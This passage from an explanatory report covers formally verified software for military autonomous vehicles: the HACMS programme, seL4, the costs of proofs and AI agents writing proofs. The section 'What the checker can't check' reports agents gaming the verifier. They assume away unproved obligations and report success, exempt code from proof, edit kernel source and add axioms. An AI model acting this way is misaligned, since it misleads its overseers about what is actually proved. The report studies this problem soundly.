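Memory safety also doesn't rule out other errors. Ivory can generate C code that overflows an integer or divides by zero, so its compiler inserted about 2,500 checks for these errors in the quadcopter's flight software. The team tried to prove with a model checker that the checks never fail, but the program grew too large for the model checker to handle in full, and some checks depended on data from the hardware. The team left the rest of the proof for later. Ivory alone also gives no high assurance that a component computes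 the right thing.

Researchers generated the code for one of the helicopter's components from a mathematical description through verified steps. The component decides whether the aircraft is on the ground, where the control software uses gentler settings that can't keep a flying helicopter stable. Fisher and colleagues write that the component was functionally correct and that seL4 protected it from tampering. According to Rockwell Collins, it never flew and was shown only in simulation, because demonstrating a compromised version near the ground was too risky. The team had also built it into the flight control computer, which ran the commercial operating system VxWorks instead of seL4 and still used the old C code for its innermost control loop.

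The team proved properties of an architecture model of the whole system, including that the helicopter acts on a navigation command only if the sender has authority over navigation. To keep the analysis manageable, they assumed that tasks never interrupt one another and that messages keep their meaning when one component encodes them and another decodes them. Tools then generated the code connecting the components from the same model. Part of the team's argument that this code matches the model was that the translation is simple enough to inspect.

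seL4's developers had proofs for some of this connecting code, but not for every kind of channel. Their proof of system initialisation covered a precise model of the initialiser, not yet its code. They describe the link between the kernel's theorems and the security of the whole system as informal.

The programme also excluded jamming, physical tampering and hardware faults from the start. It did not look at harmful commands that are authenticated and correctly formed, such as an operator's mistake or an order from a hijacked ground station. The geofence limits the damage from such commands only at the boundary.

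### Different accounts of the same flight

The February 2017 flight has become the best-known result of HACMS, but accounts of it differ. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* mentions one safety pilot, who was on board because aviation rules required it and never touched the controls. DARPA describes two test pilots "at the controls", and says that it was willing to risk their lives and that they could not tell the new software from the old. Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025), in *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*, write that the safety pilots did not know the system had been hacked. Fisher and colleagues attribute the remark about handling to the 2015 flight, so later accounts may have merged the two flights.

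The accounts also differ on the attack. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a Red Team with root access to the camera's partition. In Rockwell Collins' more detailed account, the Red Team's virus was in the data recorder's partition, and Boeing wrote the malicious camera software. Both attacks were scripted. The virus carried a single command for the camera, and the team knew in advance where the false camera position would be. The safety pilot could also switch off the autonomous system at any time. The flight demonstrated containment well, but the ground tests are better evidence of security because the attackers could try whatever they liked.

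### DEF CON, the MRZR and DARPA's claims

On 6 August 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, and invited anyone to attack it. According to Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, no one succeeded. To comply with safety rules, the organisers had disabled the quadcopter's ability to fly. As in the earlier tests, an attacker could do anything to the camera software but could not get from there to the flight controls.

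Supporters emphasized this result. Gernot Heiser (2021), in *seL4 defeats DEF CON hackers*, wrote that seL4 had defeated the hackers "comprehensively", and Martin, in *Secure, Adaptable, Resilient, and Capable Systems (SARC)*, a DARPA briefing, listed the event as evidence for the approach. But a few days at a convention is a weaker test than six weeks of paid work. None of these accounts reports how many people tried or how long they spent, so it is hard to know how much their failure means.

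The Army's test is harder still to assess. In 2024 the Army applied formal methods to a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle, as part of Assured Micropatching, a DARPA programme for repairing software whose source code is no longer available. Mills and colleagues report that a red team that had hacked the vehicle could not make it do anything the operator had not approved. If they are right, the test extends the HACMS result to old software without source code. But they do not describe what the attackers were allowed to do, how long they had or which properties the engineers proved.

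DARPA says the helicopter has "yet to be successfully hacked", which is consistent with the published record, though few people have had the chance to try. It also says that a proof that software does what it should, and nothing else, "implies someone cannot hack it". This would be true only if the proof covered the entire vehicle and all its assumptions held, and neither was the case in HACMS. The attackers did destroy the camera software in phase 2, which matters for a surveillance aircraft. Rockwell Collins counts a stowed camera as a mission failure.

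Mills and colleagues also write that DARPA estimates broad use of formal methods could eliminate 80 to 90% of the military's cyber vulnerabilities. They give no method or data for the estimate, and it does not appear in DARPA's own case study of HACMS. The closest figure in that study is that roughly 80% of the flaws in a large public list relate to parsing, the step in which software reads outside input. This figure doesn't measure how many flaws any tool has removed.

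HACMS can't supply the missing evidence because it dealt with errors in code, and Fisher and colleagues list many other ways into a system, including weak passwords, bad configuration, careless users and flawed hardware. To test the estimate, researchers would need to take a sample of real military vulnerabilities and judge whether a feasible proof would have prevented each one. Until someone publishes such a study, the estimate is best treated as an opinion.

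Both aircraft were research vehicles, so they provide little evidence about years of ordinary service. During phase 3 the researchers also studied ground robots, transport vehicles, ship controls, networked weapons and satellites. Each study produced a report on which tools would help, and some included a proof of concept on part of the system. Paris Metro line 14 is still the better example of long service, with no known bugs in its proved software after nine years.

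### Where verified software has failed

Other researchers have looked for bugs in verified software and found them. Hardly any of the bugs described below contradict a theorem. The faults are in code that the proof doesn't cover, in an assumption, in the specification or in a tool.

Two studies provide most of the systematic evidence. In 2011, John Regehr and colleagues reported 325 bugs in C compilers, including some in the verified compiler CompCert. They found the bugs with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to test whether compilers translate them correctly. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs, found by reading and testing code, in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Some of these bugs crashed servers or returned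 wrong results, but none was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

**Unverified neighbouring code** is the most common cause of bugs in verified systems. Of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found, 11 were in the thin layer that connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the operating system. In Verdi, for example, a crash while the server was saving its state could lose data. Some of CompCert's bugs were likewise in its front end, which was unverified at the time. The developers have since fixed and verified it.

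The HACMS team had the same experience while building the quadcopter. Rockwell Collins names device drivers as the largest source of delay and debugging. One communication driver failed to clear its interrupt signal, so the processor kept responding to the same signal until the system fell behind and failed. This happened only under heavy load. The team found the cause two weeks before the phase 2 demonstration, after at least a person-month of work. Another driver's clock ran 33% slow.

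Code from two generators that each looked correct could also be incompatible. One generator's code took the current time as a number, while the other's took the memory address of that number. C's linker, which joins separately compiled files, does not check that such types match, so the program built without errors and then occasionally froze.

seL4's recent security faults fit the pattern too, since the worst of them was in the unproved x86 configuration described earlier.

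CompCert's other bugs came from false assumptions in its model of the processor. On PowerPC, certain instructions have room for only a 16-bit offset. The model omitted this limit, so CompCert could generate an instruction with an offset too large to fit. The proof was valid for the modeled processor, but the real one could not have executed the instruction. In this case the assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected the code before it could do harm.

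The cache bug in seL4's fully verified Arm configuration, described earlier, had a similar cause.

Verified systems can also leak information through side channels, which aren't bugs in the code. seL4's confidentiality theorem leaves out timing channels, for example. In 2014 David Cock and colleagues measured such channels on seL4 for about 2,000 hours and found that several defences were highly effective on older processors but weaker on newer ones. Hardware flaws can also break HACMS' assumption of correct hardware. Rockwell Collins lists Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells, as outside the kernel's guarantees. Meltdown, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, let programs on most Intel processors read the operating system's memory.

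**Wrong specifications.** Three of the bugs in Fonseca and colleagues' study were in specifications. One specification was meant to guarantee that a server carries out each request exactly once, but did not. Such errors may be more common than this count indicates, because the proof still succeeds and a tester can notice the problem only by knowing what the developers meant. The same can happen in a model of a vehicle, as with the car controllers described earlier, which had a valid safety proof but drove too fast to stop.

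**Faulty tools.** The remaining two bugs were in verification tools, and at least one could lead a tool to accept an incorrect program. Such faults are rare, but they can undermine every proof that depends on the tool. Two cases described earlier also involved tools: the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which relied on trusting Lean's compiler, and GCC's miscompilation of a function in seL4's library.

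These results also suggest that testing is still worthwhile at the boundary between verified and unverified code. About six years of processor time testing CompCert with Csmith turned up no errors in its verified middle stages, where every other compiler tested had bugs. Fonseca and colleagues built a test tool aimed at the boundary, and it could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found.

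## What does verification cost, and is AI making it cheaper?

Much of the code around these systems is unverified because proving it correct would have cost too much. Published cost figures vary widely, even for the same project, mainly because they include different work.

### What the best-known proofs cost

Fisher and colleagues report that seL4 took 13 person-years, with 2 spent designing and building the kernel and 11 proving it correct. The seL4 team spent another 9 on its proof tools. Most other figures are sums of these. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) gives 22 person-years, which matches the total. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, give about 20 person-years of proof effort, which is the 11 plus the 9. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a funding call from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention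 Agency, gives about 27 without a breakdown. The 5 person-years beyond the total of 22 may cover later work such as the integrity and confidentiality proofs.

Published figures for the length of the proof vary too. Fisher and colleagues give 480,000 lines for about 10,000 lines of C, or 48 lines of proof per line of code. Zhang and colleagues give roughly 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 per line. The lower figure seems to describe the original proof, since *Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015) pairs it with the same 11 person-years. The higher figure probably includes theorems the team added later.

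Fisher and colleagues report 42,000 lines and 3 person-years for CompCert, while ARIA reports about 100,000 lines and 6 person-years. These figures seem to describe an earlier and a later version, because both work out to around 15,000 lines per person-year. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) divides the 42,000 lines into 6,000 for the compiler, 4,000 that define what programs in each language mean, and 32,000 for the proof.

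The table adds three more systems from Fisher and colleagues' survey and the Pancake Ethernet driver described earlier.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RockSalt, a browser sandbox | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | under 2 |
| seL4 | 10,000 | 480,000 | 48 | 13 |
| SHA-256/HMAC, cryptographic functions | 407 | 14,400 | 35 | not given |
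| CertiKOS, a hypervisor | 2,000 | 18,500 | 9 | 1 |
| CompCert | 6,000 | 32,000 | 5 | 3 |
| Ethernet driver in Pancake | 411 | 558 | 1.4 | about 0.25 |

The driver's ratio is so low because an SMT solver found most of the proof steps and people wrote only the annotations. For hand-written proofs, effort depends more on the length of the specification than on the length of the code. *QED at Large* (2020) cites two studies of seL4 that support Heiser's estimate that effort grows with the square of a specification's size. One found that effort rises in proportion to the length of a proof, and the other found that a proof's length rises with the square of the length of the property it proves.

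*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper on LionsOS, puts the cost of seL4 at about $350 per line of code, based on 12 person-years and 8,500 lines. seL4's developers have compared this with an industry rule of thumb of about $1,000 per line for high-assurance software built by conventional methods. The comparison somewhat understates seL4's cost because it leaves out the work on tools. At $350 a line, the kernel cost about $3 million, or $250,000 per person-year. Including the tools brings the total to 22 person-years, or about $640 per line at the same rate, and this still doesn't cover certifying a product. With the tools already built, the team expected a second, similar kernel to take 8 person-years, about twice the estimate for an equivalent kernel without any proof.

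Verified software can also run more slowly. Programmers make software fast by adding shortcuts for common cases, and each shortcut needs its own proof. Fisher and colleagues report that seL4 took 227 processor cycles to deliver a standard message, against 206 for a related unverified kernel. Code compiled with CompCert ran 12% slower than code compiled with GCC at a common optimisation level.

Fisher and colleagues point out that whether verification is worth the money depends on what the bugs would have cost and who would have paid for them. Software makers have rarely been liable for flaws in their code. If they were, proofs that now look too expensive might become a good investment.

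### The cost of changing verified software

A proof covers one version of a program, but a vehicle's software keeps changing while the vehicle is in use. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that verification would fail because programs change, and nobody would spend years on a proof unless the program stayed the same. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* gives an example that partly supports them. When seL4's developers added one feature, reply capabilities, verifying the kernel again took about a person-year.

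A small edit can be this expensive because every operation must preserve every invariant. A kernel with 50 operations and 40 invariants, for example, needs 2,000 small proofs. Adding an operation requires 40 more. Adding a field to a data structure that all the operations use could affect any of the 2,000 proofs, as well as the refinement proofs that connect the specification to the code.

A proof can also break even though its theorem is still true. Most of seL4's proofs are lists of commands to the proof assistant, such as "simplify, then apply this lemma to what remains". If an edit causes the simplification to leave two goals instead of one, the next command may fail or apply to the wrong goal. Somebody then has to work out what the original author was doing and write new commands.

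Proof repair means adapting an existing proof to a changed program or specification. It is hardest when the change makes an invariant false. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes a case in a verified garbage collector, the part of a language's software that reclaims unused memory. The old invariant failed once programs could modify existing objects. The final theorem stayed the same, but the developers had to replace the assumption behind the invariant and repair the proofs. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs), for the remaining repairs.

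There is little data on what maintenance costs over many years. PROVERS, a DARPA programme, aims to make maintenance affordable for ordinary engineers, and researchers have begun to measure how well AI does it. *VerusWeave* (2026) tested four coding agents, all using the same language model, on broken proofs about concurrent programs. Each agent repaired between 56 and 64 of 75 isolated gaps, but only 5 to 8 of 17 whole modules, where several repairs have to fit together. The seven gaps that no agent repaired all involved atomic operations, which other processor cores can't interrupt partway through.

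The proof of the xv6 kernel is more encouraging. It concerns the kernel's binary, so any change to the source code can alter instructions and addresses throughout the program and break many proofs. Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT, who ran the project, doubt that human proof engineers would tolerate this. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, they report that an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours after each source change. Changing a specification took much longer because many other files depended on it.

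### How a language model writes a proof

In the basic method, a language model proposes a proof and a proof checker tests it. If the check fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. In the earlier steering check, for example, an agent might first use abs(u). The verifier would reject that version and report the value −32,768, and the agent would then rewrite the check without abs.

Nobody has to trust the AI model that writes a proof, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs whatever their source. A model that is wrong nine times out of ten is still useful if checking is fast.

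The error messages are essential. When Wei and colleagues produced the robot controllers described earlier, all 15 runs with feedback from the verifiers ended in verified code, while none of the 30 single attempts without it did. Compiler feedback alone wasn't enough either. But more retries don't always help. *IsabeLLM* (2026), which proves lemmas about consensus protocols, reduced its limit from five rounds to three because the later rounds almost never worked.

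Other systems search for a proof one step at a time. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, trained a small model to suggest the next command in an Isabelle proof. At each step, their system generates 128 suggestions, tries to fix the ones Isabelle rejects, and runs the rest. It then discards duplicates and any goal for which a separate tool finds a counterexample, and continues from the states the model ranks highest. If the search fails, it passes the best remaining states to Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that calls automatic provers. For one theorem about adding signed integers, the model suggested 8,445 steps. About 44% led to duplicates, and 52% of the rest led to false goals.

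### How well the models do

In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications for "vericoding", in which a model receives a specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets it. According to ARIA, off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Some of the difference probably comes from the tools, because Dafny and Verus use SMT solvers to find many of the proof steps, while a Lean proof usually has to spell out more of them.

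High scores on small tasks don't guarantee success on large ones. Wei and colleagues cite one benchmark on which success fell by 92% when the proof had to span several functions, and another, in Lean, on which models solved about 1 of 161 problems from start to finish. Both results are from earlier models and may be out of date.

seL4 provides a harder test, because its proofs came from a real project. In an earlier study, GPT-4 proved 27% of 340 selected seL4 theorems. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a company's own computers, and it proved 51.67% of 660 theorems. It writes each proof in one go, with an explanation of every step. He and colleagues' search proved 77.6% of about 2,800 theorems, against 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone. The three studies used different theorems, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

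He and colleagues' system proved 77.6% of the theorems, but those theorems account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs. Short proofs are much more common than long ones, and the system succeeded only about 20% of the time when the human proof was more than ten lines long. Finding a proof took 139 minutes on average, though most took less than 10 minutes, on a server with 96 processor cores and six high-end GPUs.

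These tests also leave out much of the seL4 team's work. The models receive a theorem that is known to be true and correctly worded, often with the right helper lemmas already proved, whereas the team had to discover all of that. seL4's proofs are also public, so a model may have memorised them. He and colleagues compared their system's proofs with the human ones and found little similarity, especially for longer proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) takes the further precaution of running the agent without a network connection or access to earlier versions of the files.

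### Whole systems

The xv6 proof is the strongest evidence so far that AI can write the proof for an entire system. Kaashoek and Zeldovich finished it in 102 days, including building the framework it relies on. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote nearly 1.27 million lines of proof, definitions and specifications. Even if both researchers worked full time, that is a little over half a person-year, compared with 11 for the seL4 proof. Fisher and colleagues had advised against verifying existing code, because it's easier to write code and proof together. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6, which was not designed for verification, and changed little of it beyond fixing bugs.

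The comparison with seL4 isn't entirely fair. The xv6 proof covers several processor cores, a file system and recovery from power failures, none of which seL4's proof covers. But it doesn't show that the kernel keeps making progress. Nor does it show that secrets can't leak from one process to another, which seL4's confidentiality theorem addresses. xv6 is also a teaching system, and the two researchers are leading experts in verifying operating systems. Their prompts added up to about three times the length of their paper.

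The researchers had to supply most of the ideas for structuring the proof. At first the agents described every file-system operation in terms of individual bytes on the disk, and the proofs became unmanageable, so the researchers made them use abstract notions of files and directories instead. When a goal was too vague, an agent could spend days adding lemmas without getting any closer. The usual remedy was to throw the work away and start again with a more precise goal, which took three attempts in three cases.

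*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a similar experiment at the German company secunet. AI agents wrote cryptographic and network software in SPARK, a language for high-integrity systems, and proved it free of run-time errors and, for a few components, functionally correct. For one encryption scheme, a junior developer needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to produce a comparable program and proof, while the agent needed about six hours of supervision. That is a 40-fold reduction, or about 20-fold after including the time spent on review and on preparing the agent's instructions. This is a single comparison, which Philipp calls illustrative.

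The computing costs in such reports can be misleadingly low. Philipp spent €150 on three components. But many researchers use flat-rate subscriptions, and *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) notes that these are heavily discounted compared with paying per request. The project bought $600 of subscriptions for its own agent, but set aside $3,000 for a rival agent that had to be run at full price. More ambitious projects will cost far more. ARIA expects each of its teams, typically two to four people, to spend up to £200,000 on computing in every eight-week cycle.

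### What the checker can't check

A checker can reject an invalid proof, but it can't determine whether the theorem is worth proving. One program written by Philipp's agents encoded two bits of a message per number, which was right for the smallest version of the encryption scheme but wrong for the larger ones. Another swapped two inputs when calculating encryption keys. Every proof still succeeded because no specification mentioned the property that was wrong. Test data exposed the first error, and an attempt to communicate with OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation, exposed the second.

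Agents also cheat when that is easier than finding a proof. One of Philipp's agents couldn't prove some of its obligations, so it told the verifier to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, agents marked parts of the code as exempt from proof. An agent working on xv6 got stuck on the function that allocates new files, which couldn't be proved correct because of a bug elsewhere in the kernel. The agent once changed the kernel's source code to make the proof work, and another time added the missing fact as an axiom. The researchers caught the axiom because their system automatically listed every axiom the main theorem used.

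Such lists don't show when a theorem is true but useless. For a while, the xv6 project had a theorem that the file system survives crashes. The theorem assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it didn't cover data a user had saved. An agent had recorded this assumption in its design notes, but among so many other details that the researchers didn't read it. They found out only when they asked whether the work was finished.

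Reviewers can skip the proofs, but they must still read the theorem and every definition it depends on. For xv6's most general theorem, these definitions take up 6,660 lines, not counting the hardware model and other outside libraries, which is about the same length as the kernel itself (6,657 lines). Theorems about more specific behaviour, such as the one describing what appears on the screen when a user types certain commands, can be easier to judge. A reviewer may still have to read about as much as before, but definitions shared by several theorems need only one review.

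The hardware model needs checking too. While working on xv6, the researchers found a bug in the official RISC-V processor model that could let one core restore a memory mapping another had just deleted. They noticed the bug because it prevented them from completing a proof. If a model instead behaves better than the real processor, the error makes proofs easier and might go unnoticed, as happened with CompCert's PowerPC model.

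Physical assumptions are even harder to get right. An agent gets no error message when the road is wet and the brakes are weaker than the model assumes. The right figure can only come from measurements on real vehicles, and cheaper proofs don't make those measurements cheaper.

### Will verification become routine?

The optimistic case starts with proof-writing, which has been the main expense. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. If agents can write most of the proofs, small teams could verify programs that nobody would have attempted before, and keep the proofs up to date as the programs change. ARIA is betting in its call that this is already possible for security-critical components. Many products also need the same network protocols and cryptographic functions, so engineers could reuse one carefully reviewed specification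 across all of them.

AI may also make specifications cheaper. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that language models can draft them and that automated measures can judge their quality at least as well as experts. Cheap proofs can also help improve specifications. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich weren't sure about a specification, they had an agent try to prove it, expecting it to fail, and they learned what to fix from where it got stuck.

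The pessimistic case is that people will still have to decide what the software should do. *Intent Formalization* itself calls the gap between what users want and what they have written down the bottleneck, and lists validating specifications among the open problems. If AI had cut the 11 person-years of proof for seL4 by a factor of 20, the total would have fallen from 13 person-years to about 2.6. Even if the proofs had taken no work, the 2 person-years of design and construction would have remained. AI can speed up some of that work too, but people still have to choose the requirements and check them.

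Both cases are plausible, for different kinds of software. Engineers can precisely specify how a kernel, device driver or network protocol should behave, and the evidence from xv6 and secunet suggests that verifying such components is becoming much cheaper. Driving software also has to deal with tyres, weather and other people. Proofs were only ever part of the cost of verifying it, and a cheap proof based on an unrealistic model could give false confidence. The number of people who can judge such models isn't growing nearly as fast as the number of proofs.

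## How has the United States government paid for verified software?

Proofs often need funding before anyone knows whether they will be useful. DARPA has provided most of the funding for autonomous vehicles in the United States. Since 2012, it has paid for verification tools, vehicles to try them on, and attackers to test the results. Getting the military to adopt the tools has been harder.

### How a DARPA programme works

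DARPA has no laboratories of its own. It hires a programme manager for a few years, usually from a university or a company, and gives that person money to solve one problem. The manager invites proposals and signs contracts with several teams, which may compete or may each build part of one system. The work runs in phases with a test at the end of each, and DARPA can drop a team between phases. The money stops when the programme ends. By then a military service or a company is supposed to have taken over the result and the cost of maintaining it, a step DARPA calls transition.

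HACMS followed the pattern closely. Kathleen Fisher, its first manager, presented the plan to possible contractors on 21 February 2012, according to the agenda in DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012). Three people managed it in turn over the next five years.

No member of the Air Team could have rebuilt the helicopter alone. An Australian laboratory supplied seL4, and Galois designed the Ivory and Tower languages. Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota worked on tools for analysing the system's architecture, and Boeing knew the helicopter. Universities normally need publications and contractors need sales, but DARPA paid all of them to produce one aircraft that flew. Working on the same aircraft also exposed faults that separate projects would probably have missed, such as the incompatible code generators described earlier.

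DARPA also wanted to help industry use the software commercially after developing it for military vehicles, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. Infosecurity Magazine's *DARPA seeks to beef up embedded computer system security* describes a planned set of publicly available tools for both markets. But DARPA can't choose who benefits from public tools. seL4 became open source in 2014, and its largest reported civilian use is in cars made by NIO, a Chinese company.

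### What HACMS cost

DARPA's budget documents show funding for HACMS rising through fiscal year 2015, then falling to nothing in 2018. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014), part of the agency's yearly request to Congress, lists $16.1 million for the program in 2013. The 2015 *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* lists $23.9 million for 2014 and an estimated $24.0 million for 2015. An exhibit from May 2017 lists $20.5 million for 2016, an estimated $13.0 million for 2017 and nothing for 2018. The five years from 2013 to 2017 total about $97.4 million, excluding any spending in fiscal 2012 and anything the contractors paid for themselves.

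DARPA asked for $34.5 million for HACMS in 2016, but the programme got about 40% less than that.

At the previous section's rate of $250,000 per person-year, seL4 and its proof tools cost about $5.5 million. HACMS cost roughly 18 times as much as the kernel at its centre, before adjusting for inflation. The extra money went towards showing that a verified kernel could protect a real aircraft, which involved new languages, further proofs, work on four vehicles, Boeing's engineering and the Red Team.

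### The programmes that followed

HACMS left several obstacles to ordinary use, and DARPA started separate programmes to deal with them.

The HACMS aircraft had needed experts to decide where each barrier should go. Cyber Assured Systems Engineering, or CASE, was meant to make such decisions part of normal system design. DARPA contrasts it with the usual practice, in which engineers build a system, attackers test it and the engineers redesign it. The agency requested $17.0 million for CASE in fiscal 2018, the year after HACMS funding ended.

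*Automated SysML v2 System Model to Memory-Safe Language Code Generation* (Hardin, 2025) describes BriefCASE, a set of tools that Collins Aerospace and its partners built. BriefCASE searches an engineer's model of a system's architecture for weaknesses and turns them into requirements. In the vehicle with the radio and steering components, one requirement might be that every message from the radio passes through a filter. The tools can then add the filter to the model, generate its code from a formal specification and build the whole system for seL4.

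A tool called AGREE checks the design using a contract for each component, with assumptions about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. Suppose the steering component assumes commands between −30 and 30, and the filter guarantees commands between −25 and 25. The guarantee implies the assumption, so the components are compatible. Engineers can rewrite the code inside the filter without checking the steering component again, as long as the filter still meets its contract. If somebody loosens the filter's limit to 35, AGREE reports a counterexample, such as a command of 32.

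A certifier also needs an argument that the finished system is secure, known as an assurance case. A tool called Resolute builds one from the same model. Hardin shows a rule for the claim that other programs cannot alter a program's memory. The claim holds if the program runs on seL4. Otherwise, every program that shares the memory must be memory-safe. The rule conveniently turns a theorem about the kernel into evidence about a vehicle, but as shown it checks only the operating system's name. It would also accept a version of seL4 with no finished proof, which is apparently what the HACMS helicopter flew.

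Mills and colleagues describe the tools of ARCOS (Automated Rapid Certification of Software) as automating the evaluation of assurance evidence, so that certifiers can decide whether the risk of using a piece of software is acceptable. Certifiers cannot decide this from a proof alone, because they must also weigh its assumptions, the test results and the parts of the system that have no proof.

SafeDocs dealt with parsers, the code that reads input from outside. In the example vehicle, a parser turns bytes received by radio into a steering command, and an attacker can send any bytes. SafeDocs produced tools that generate secure parsers, so nobody has to write them by hand.

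Two more programmes dealt with old software, which makes up most of what the military runs. V-SPELLS develops tools for modernising large legacy programs. Before engineers can replace one part of such a program, they must find out how the rest of the program depends on it, which is often undocumented. Assured Micropatching, which the Army tried on its MRZR vehicle, covers the harder case in which engineers have only the binary.

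DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Colloquium convenes 300+ leaders* (2025) reports that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the National Archives already use tools from SafeDocs and Assured Micropatching. It claims "proven impact" but gives no figures.

### PROVERS and the ordinary engineer

Few defence contractors employ people who can write proofs. Cofer (2024), in *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)*, compares them with large technology companies, which have skilled staff, plenty of money and control over how they develop software. Contractors greatly need secure software but struggle to recruit specialists. Verification tools are often fragile and don't fit the way contractors already work.

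PROVERS is DARPA's attempt to close this gap. According to DARPA's *PROVERS*, the 42-month programme has three phases, and its tools are for engineers with no background in formal methods. The programme grew out of a smaller project on using AI to write and maintain proofs. Some teams develop the tools and others supply real systems to try them on. A red team attacks the results, and a separate research centre measures how well the tools work.

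BAE Systems supplies one of the systems. Defense and Munitions, a trade publication, reports that BAE's research division has a $6 million contract. BAE has to show how the tools fit into developing and certifying a military system, and its engineers tell the tools' developers how to make them easier to use. DARPA is paying BAE about as much to try out verification tools as seL4 and its proof tools originally cost.

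Collins leads INSPECTA, the team that works with seL4. Proofcraft extends the kernel's proofs, and UNSW Sydney develops LionsOS and verifies its components. Carnegie Mellon University improves the Rust verifier Verus. Kansas State University generates code from architecture models, and the University of Kansas works on repairing proofs with AI.

Like the Air Team in HACMS, INSPECTA pairs an open vehicle with a military one. DornerWorks maintains the open drone platform, and Collins provides the mission computer for the Army's Launched Effects, a family of small drones that launch from tubes.

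INSPECTA's tools are meant to work much like the automatic tests that software companies run after every change. An engineer draws the architecture in SysML v2, a standard modelling language, and attaches a contract to each component. A tool then generates the code that connects the components. For each component, it also generates an empty Rust program and a version of the contract that Verus can check. The engineer fills in the program and submits it. If a check on the architecture model fails, the engineer gets an email.

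Counterexamples can be hard for non-specialists to understand, so Collins also uses language models to explain them and suggest repairs. Hardin notes that a model checker rejects any suggestion that doesn't work. But if a language model repairs a failure by weakening what a component has to guarantee, the check may well succeed, leaving a valid proof of a weaker contract. Hardin says the tools let engineers produce assurance for the whole system without deep expertise, but he reports no trial with such engineers in his slides. PROVERS most needs a result from such a trial, and the separate research centre is there to measure it.

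According to Trustworthy Systems' *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)*, the project's first phase was planned to run from March 2024 to March 2025, the second until September 2026, and the third until September 2027.

The team's main public demonstration is the simulated surveillance mission with several drones, described earlier, in which part of Collins' mission software ran unmodified on seL4. Cofer (2025) reports in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* that the drones behaved as they had in an earlier flight demonstration. Two of the applications ran outside seL4 in the simulation laboratory, because the mission software needs several processor cores to run fast enough and seL4's multikernel was still under development. The team used a development board because Collins expected to change the flight hardware soon. The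 team's next steps were to add multikernel support, move to the new hardware and put a firewall and a behaviour monitor around the mission software.

The demonstration therefore shows that existing mission software can move to seL4 with little trouble. Cofer describes no attack on the system, so the demonstration was not a security test.

The clearest progress since then has been in the seL4 kernel. Proofcraft's tasks in INSPECTA included making the kernel's proofs easier to move between processors and extending them to MCS, the version of seL4 with time budgets. The wider coverage of Arm platforms and the MCS proof for RISC-V, both described earlier, match those tasks. They help every user of seL4, including those with no connection to the military.

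### From research to a weapon in service

In July 2024, Army Secretary Christine Wormuth flew in an autonomous Black Hawk helicopter. After landing, she asked how the Army could keep enemies from hacking its autonomous aircraft and using them against it. DARPA director Stefanie Tompkins told her about HACMS, which had ended seven years earlier. Mills and colleagues, who describe this exchange, also mention several later projects between DARPA and the Army, but call the projects' successes "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services".

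Officials call the gap between research and regular use the "valley of death". It exists partly because of how the Pentagon divides its money. The Pentagon paid for HACMS from its applied research budget, which does not cover putting new software into a whole fleet. The office in charge of a weapon has money for upgrades, but it also has a delivery date, and unfamiliar tools could make it late.

In the Resilient Software Systems Capstone, DARPA and a military service share the cost of using formal methods on equipment that is already in operation. Each project has about 24 months and will measure how much more resilient the software becomes and how much time, money and expertise this takes. DARPA plans to collect the lessons in a guide for other weapons programmes.

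The first weapon is the Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone made by General Atomics. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) says the Air Force chose it because the technical barriers were lower than elsewhere and the organisation was more open to change. This is sensible for a first attempt, but success with the Reaper wouldn't show that the method works in harder cases.

Software upgrades for older weapons typically take 12 to 18 months to develop and test for security. DARPA wants to do more of the checking while engineers are still writing the code. Its tools extract models of the software's behaviour from existing source code, examine that behaviour and generate documents for certifiers. Some of these documents support the Authority to Operate, the approval a US government system needs before use.

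This may be quite different from what seL4's developers did. The announcement does not specify any property that anyone will prove about the MQ-9. It describes the examination of the software's behaviour as "dynamic", which usually means running the software, so the result could be closer to very thorough testing than to a proof. Any proof about an extracted model would also depend on how accurately the model represents the software, as with the robot controllers that Wei and colleagues verified.

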